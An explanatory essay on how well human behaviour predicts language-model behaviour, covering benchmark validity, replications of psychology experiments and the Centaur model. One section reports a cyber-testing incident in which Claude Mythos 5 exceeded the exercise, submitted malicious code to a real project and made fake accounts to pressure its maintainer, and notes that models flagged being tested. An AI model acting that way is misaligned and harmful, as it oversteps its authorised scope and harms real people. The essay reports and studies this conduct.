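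In another check, models produced an example or non-example of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the least consistent on this check, yet had two of the three lowest failure rates on the automatic test. If both tests measured the same faulty grasp of concepts, their results should agree more closely. The argument about keystones is sound whatever the failure rates are, but Mancoridis and colleagues have not established how often models fail in ways that people don't.

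### What a benchmark score is evidence of

Developers often report exam results as evidence of general ability. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources, and only 32.4% of the articles compared models with a human baseline. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Reusing an exam also carries over choices that its writers made for people. The review's example is AIME, a mathematics competition that uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand because entrants can't use calculators. A person who solves the problems could presumably handle larger numbers with a little more time, but a model's score doesn't show that it could. Bean and colleagues recommend testing variations such as larger numbers directly, and separately measuring side skills such as following a required answer format.

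The fact that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together across models does not necessarily show a general ability like the one psychologists infer from people's test results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind scores on a public leaderboard mostly tracked model size, with larger models doing better at nearly everything. Kearns therefore included size in the statistical model as a cause of abilities, and this predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on the relation between size and performance. So one benchmark can help forecast another without measuring a human-like ability, though a forecast based on size is of little use for choosing between two models of the same size.

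### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Questionnaires cover conduct in general, but an incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a model's view of one particular act with what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

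UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. The researchers found similar but usually less pronounced problems in other companies' models. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour outside tests has improved.

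During the attacks, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. This was true in the replays, so a model that disbelieved the message about a real person was right. But the people in the original incident were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's reasons for thinking otherwise were invalid. The model may have sincerely believed that they were simulated, or it may have been justifying something it was going to do anyway.

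People's stated views are also an unreliable guide to their actions. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses, over 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. A 1969 review by the psychologist Allan Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.3. Later research found that views about a specific act predict it better than general attitudes do.

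Mythos 5 behaved worse than its stated views, unlike LaPiere's hosts, so Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s are a closer match. Milgram described the procedure to 110 people, who all said they would at some point refuse to keep giving a stranger electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65% of the actual participants continued to the highest level. A forecaster who knew this would not assume that a model will refrain from an attack it calls harmful.

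Human behaviour is a less reliable guide to how a model responds to whether the victim is real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2020 and found that, in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no such difference, though the model may not have believed this, and no one has run the same exercise with human security testers. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence about a model even when the model states in its reasoning that nobody is real.

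## Psychology experiments repeated on language models

Most of the failures in the earlier cases became known because they surprised someone or because researchers went looking for them. The ARC-AGI games had to be hard for AI systems, and the researchers in the consultant experiment pretested their business problem until GPT-4 couldn't do it. Hardly anyone writes about a model that did what a person would have done. A collection like this therefore can't show how often human behaviour mispredicts what models do. Even if human behaviour correctly predicted 98% of 10,000 model behaviours, the other 200 would be enough for a very long list.

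Estimating how often human behaviour mispredicts AI behaviour requires tests that were chosen for other reasons. Published psychology experiments come fairly close, because psychologists designed them to learn about people and the human results are already published.

### How many effects reappear

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) searched five journals for experiments in which people read a scenario and respond to it. They randomly drew ten suitable articles from each journal, which gave them 154 studies. For each study, they told GPT-4 to imagine it was a human participant, gave it the original materials where they could, and collected one and a half times as many responses as the original had.

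A main effect is the difference one factor makes, such as whether a manager in a story apologises. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, for example if an apology does more for a new manager than for an old one. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the 417 main effects that were clear and significant in people, and 47% of the 83 interactions. A result counted as reproduced only if it was significant and in the same direction as in people. The study later grew to 156 experiments, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives the study's final ranges as 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions.

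Published effects don't always replicate in new samples of people either. Cui and colleagues cite one large project that replicated 36% to 47% of effects and another that replicated 85%, so 76% seems fairly good by comparison.

But GPT-4 also produced significant results for 71.6% of the main effects that were not significant in people. The paper's totals imply that it produced significant results, in either direction, for about 91% of the effects that were significant in people. A significant result in GPT-4 is therefore only slightly more likely when people show the effect than when they don't. As the researchers suggest, some of the effects not found in people may be real ones that the original studies missed, but probably not most of them. The direction of GPT-4's results is more informative. It matched the human direction for 81% of main effects, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

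The sizes were often wrong. GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the human ones, and only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original value. One reason is that its answers vary less than people's. A common measure of effect size is

effect size = difference between the two group averages / standard deviation within the groups

If an apology raises ratings by 0.5 points for both people and a model, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for people and 0.5 for the model, the effect size is 0.33 for people and 1 for the model. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), some models answered so uniformly that the researchers couldn't calculate an effect.

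GPT-4 was less likely to reproduce effects involving race or ethnicity, and somewhat less likely to reproduce those involving ethics. Cui and colleagues think this is because developers train models to avoid controversial answers. Someone who expected GPT-4 to show a prejudice found in people would often have been wrong. GPT-4 was also less likely to reproduce small effects. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports the same pattern for published findings about media and marketing.

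### Classic experiments on newer models

Newer models did worse on a different set of experiments. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 well-known studies and ran them on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They chose the studies from about 100 because the materials were clear and later research on people supported the main effects. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the effects were less than half or more than twice the human size.

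One of the repeated studies was Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's framing experiment, in which people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most people prefer a programme that "saves 200 people" for certain to a gamble with the same average result, but they prefer the gamble when the certain programme is described as "400 people will die". The models often chose the certain option under both wordings, so human behaviour mispredicted theirs. They were more consistent than people, which is presumably what most users would want.

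To score agreement, Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly the data from people and from the model supported a positive effect (+), a negative effect (−) or no effect (0). The score for one test is the probability that the two agree:

agreement = h₊ × a₊ + h₋ × a₋ + h₀ × a₀

where h stands for the human probabilities and a for the model's. Suppose the human data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, while the model's data make them 10% and 90% likely. The agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14.

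Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the model and on how the researchers described the participant to it. Models mostly either showed an effect clearly or clearly didn't, with 25% of individual scores above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1, so an average near 0.5 doesn't mean that models half-resembled people on each effect. Success with one kind of experiment also did little to predict success with another. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a human participant, scored 0.62 on social psychology and 0.26 on games of strategy.

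It is hard to say why these results are so much worse than GPT-4's, since the two projects differ in their models, experiments and scoring. The choice of experiments probably matters a lot. Many recent scenario studies test effects that common sense predicts, such as people trusting someone less after bad treatment. Several of the classic studies became famous because people behaved unreasonably, and developers train models to give reasonable answers.

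These projects may not measure the model's own behaviour. A model told to imagine being a participant can use information about how people behave, so it may reproduce a framing effect without being subject to it. Liu and colleagues also ran the experiments without telling the model to play a person, which is closer to how a model behaves as itself. Agreement then averaged about 0.46. Adding the instruction made no clear difference overall, as it raised agreement noticeably for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and lowered it for another 15.

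### Believable conclusions

Models did show the human tendency to let belief interfere with logic, without any role-playing. The argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid even though its conclusion is true, since horses also need water and aren't flowers. People accept arguments like this more often than equally bad ones with unbelievable conclusions. They also tend to reject valid arguments whose conclusions are false.

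*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found that language models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logic. This was true both for arguments like the one about roses and for a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Both people and models did better on the puzzle when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it was arbitrary. However, people did much worse on the puzzle than the larger models and made different mistakes.

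Here human results correctly predicted which problems would be harder for the models, but the cause may be different. A model learns from text in which most stated conclusions are true, so a true conclusion is a likely continuation whatever comes before it. These were also early models that answered without much written reasoning. Kelly and colleagues at Google found that leading models now solve nearly all short logical deduction problems, so this kind of bias can cause few errors on simple arguments.

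Language models that make human-like errors on logic problems can still reason differently from people on other tasks. In the number game, participants see a few numbers from a hidden set and judge which others belong to it. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn report that people generalise from as little as one example, using both rules and closeness. Shown 16, they might accept 32 because it is another power of two, or 17 because it is nearby. Language models needed more examples and relied more on mathematical rules.

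### Recalling a result or sharing a tendency

A model could reproduce a famous finding because the finding was in its training data, in which case the agreement would not show whether the model also matches people in unpublished experiments. Cui and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-4 for details of several of the articles, which it couldn't provide. This check is weak because a model may have learned a finding from an abstract or a news story without being able to describe the study.

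A stronger check uses experiments whose results were not public when the model's training data ended. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers of representative Americans, and the researchers compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives the correlation as 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 can't have been relying mainly on remembered results.

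GPT-4 again overestimated the effect sizes, but overestimates can still correlate highly with the true effects. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect.

The unpublished experiments may have resembled published ones. A new study of how a message changes political opinions, for example, is similar to hundreds of old ones. Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the pooled forecasts of ordinary people were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so many of these effects must be fairly easy to guess. A model can guess what people will do without being disposed to do the same.

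### The 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao, Burtch and colleagues looked for a game that models were unlikely to know and chose the 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

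Asking for 20 is the obvious safe choice. But a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which pays 19 + 20 = 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, which pays 38, and so on. Researchers count each step as one level of reasoning.

No single number is safe from undercutting, so the game's equilibrium is a mixture in which every number that players use pays the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. For asking for x to pay as much,

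x + 20 × P(other asks for x + 1) = 20

so P(other asks for x + 1) = (20 − x) / 20. With x = 19, this gives a 5% chance of 20; with x = 18, a 10% chance of 19. Continuing down to 16 uses up 75%, and the remaining 25% goes to 15. The table compares this with what Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players did.

| Request | Level of reasoning | Equilibrium | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
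| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models from early 2024. The advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 19 or 20. Against the people whose choices the table shows, asking for 19 would earn 19 + 20 × 0.06 = 20.2 shekels on average, and asking for 17 would earn 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the largest models' choices. A rule change that made 20 more attractive led more people to choose 19, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus went on choosing as before.

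The same models could recite the instructions of older games that test this kind of reasoning, but not those of the 11–20 game. Other studies had found that models reason at least as many steps ahead as people in one of the older games, where players guess a fraction of the average guess. GPT-4o also guessed much lower than people did in He and colleagues' study of economic choices. The models' recall of the older instructions suggests that familiarity explains some of their success in the older games, though the games differ in other ways too. People are also an imperfect standard, since Sotiris Georganas and colleagues reported in 2015 that a person's level in one family of games did not predict their level in another.

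I would also hesitate to call the models' reasoning shallow. In a person, asking for 19 suggests one step of thought about the other player, but a model might produce 19 for a quite different reason. Gao and colleagues found that the models' explanations didn't always match their choices.

### Shaming an elder and shaving him

In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the correlation depended on familiar wording. They changed a word or two, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. The table shows average ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from about −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral).

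| Scenario, with the change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor (mosquito) could get in | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves (food for their children) | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
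| Broke (took) the hand of a wounded combatant to gain information | −2.30, −1.16 | −3.94, −2.59 |

In the first three cases, people's ratings changed and the model's hardly did. In the last, the model's rating changed slightly more than people's, so the new wording did affect it. Some of the new sentences are odd enough to confuse readers, who could take "shave" for a misprint, and people disagreed much more about most of the reworded scenarios than about the originals. Even so, a rating of −3.28 for shutting out a mosquito is hard to defend.

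Schröder and colleagues argue that this follows from how language models learn. Training makes a model respond sensibly to text that resembles its training text, and two sentences can be almost identical in wording but opposite in meaning. This explains these errors well but is less convincing as a claim about a general limit, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the researchers note that the related confusion between words like "good" and "bad" has become rarer in larger models. Both this study and the one on the 11–20 game were designed to find failures, so they help explain why model and human responses differ but don't show how often they do.

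### A model trained to copy people

Centaur is the best-known attempt to make a model that behaves like people in any experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each record contains the instructions and what happened in each round, and Centaur learned to predict the participant's next choice.

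The test measures how much probability Centaur gave to the choices that people really made:

score = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(actual choice) over n choices

Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than psychologists' existing models did. It also did well on experiments that differed from its training set, such as a familiar task with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that it scored 0.51 on one task with two linked choices, where lower is better and guessing between two options scores 0.69. A score of 0.51 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 60%, so even a good score leaves much of people's behaviour unpredicted.

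Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. On the four tasks where it matched people best, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time. A model that followed that order would have done very badly at predicting people's choices. Centaur kept predicting people's usual choices and still beat the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of past choices, Centaur beat those models on two of the tasks.

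Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice. The claim about understanding seems too strong. Centaur is meant to predict the person in the record, and a record full of choices other than J is good evidence that this person isn't following the instruction to choose J. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions, so it used them to some extent. But the experiment shows that a high score is possible without knowing what the task is, so the score is poor evidence that Centaur chooses for the reasons people do.

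Other tests found behaviour that no person would show. Science (2025) reported that critics complained that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. Centaur also failed to reproduce the human pattern in the 11–20 game, and its moral ratings diverged from people's when Schröder and colleagues changed the wording. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to thinking.

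Even if Centaur matched people in every case, that would be little evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude behaves. Centaur agrees with human choices because its developers trained Llama to predict them. Before that extra training, Llama had the same network and general knowledge but predicted human choices less well. Developers train ordinary chatbots to be useful, which sometimes means avoiding what people do.

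### From tested experiments to untested ones

A replication rate is a reasonable forecast for another experiment chosen in the same way and run on the same model. GPT-4 would have roughly a three in four chance of reproducing a significant main effect from a new scenario study drawn from the same five journals. Cui and colleagues left out studies that involved real-life experiences, physical behaviour, teamwork or long periods of time, so the figure doesn't cover those. It applies even less to what people now use models for, such as spending a day on a software project.

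In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers commonly show that a model agrees with people on some experiments, then use it in place of people on others. The scores from Liu and colleagues show why this is risky. When models reproduce some effects almost perfectly and miss others entirely, an average of 50% doesn't help predict whether they will reproduce a new one. Knowing whether the new effect involves social judgement or a game of strategy would help more, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5.

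Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour rather than people's can usually run a new text experiment on the model several hundred times. This takes little effort and gives direct evidence of what that model does with that wording. People are most tempted to use human behaviour as a guide when nobody can run the test beforehand, as with rare emergencies or long unsupervised work, and these replications leave out those situations.
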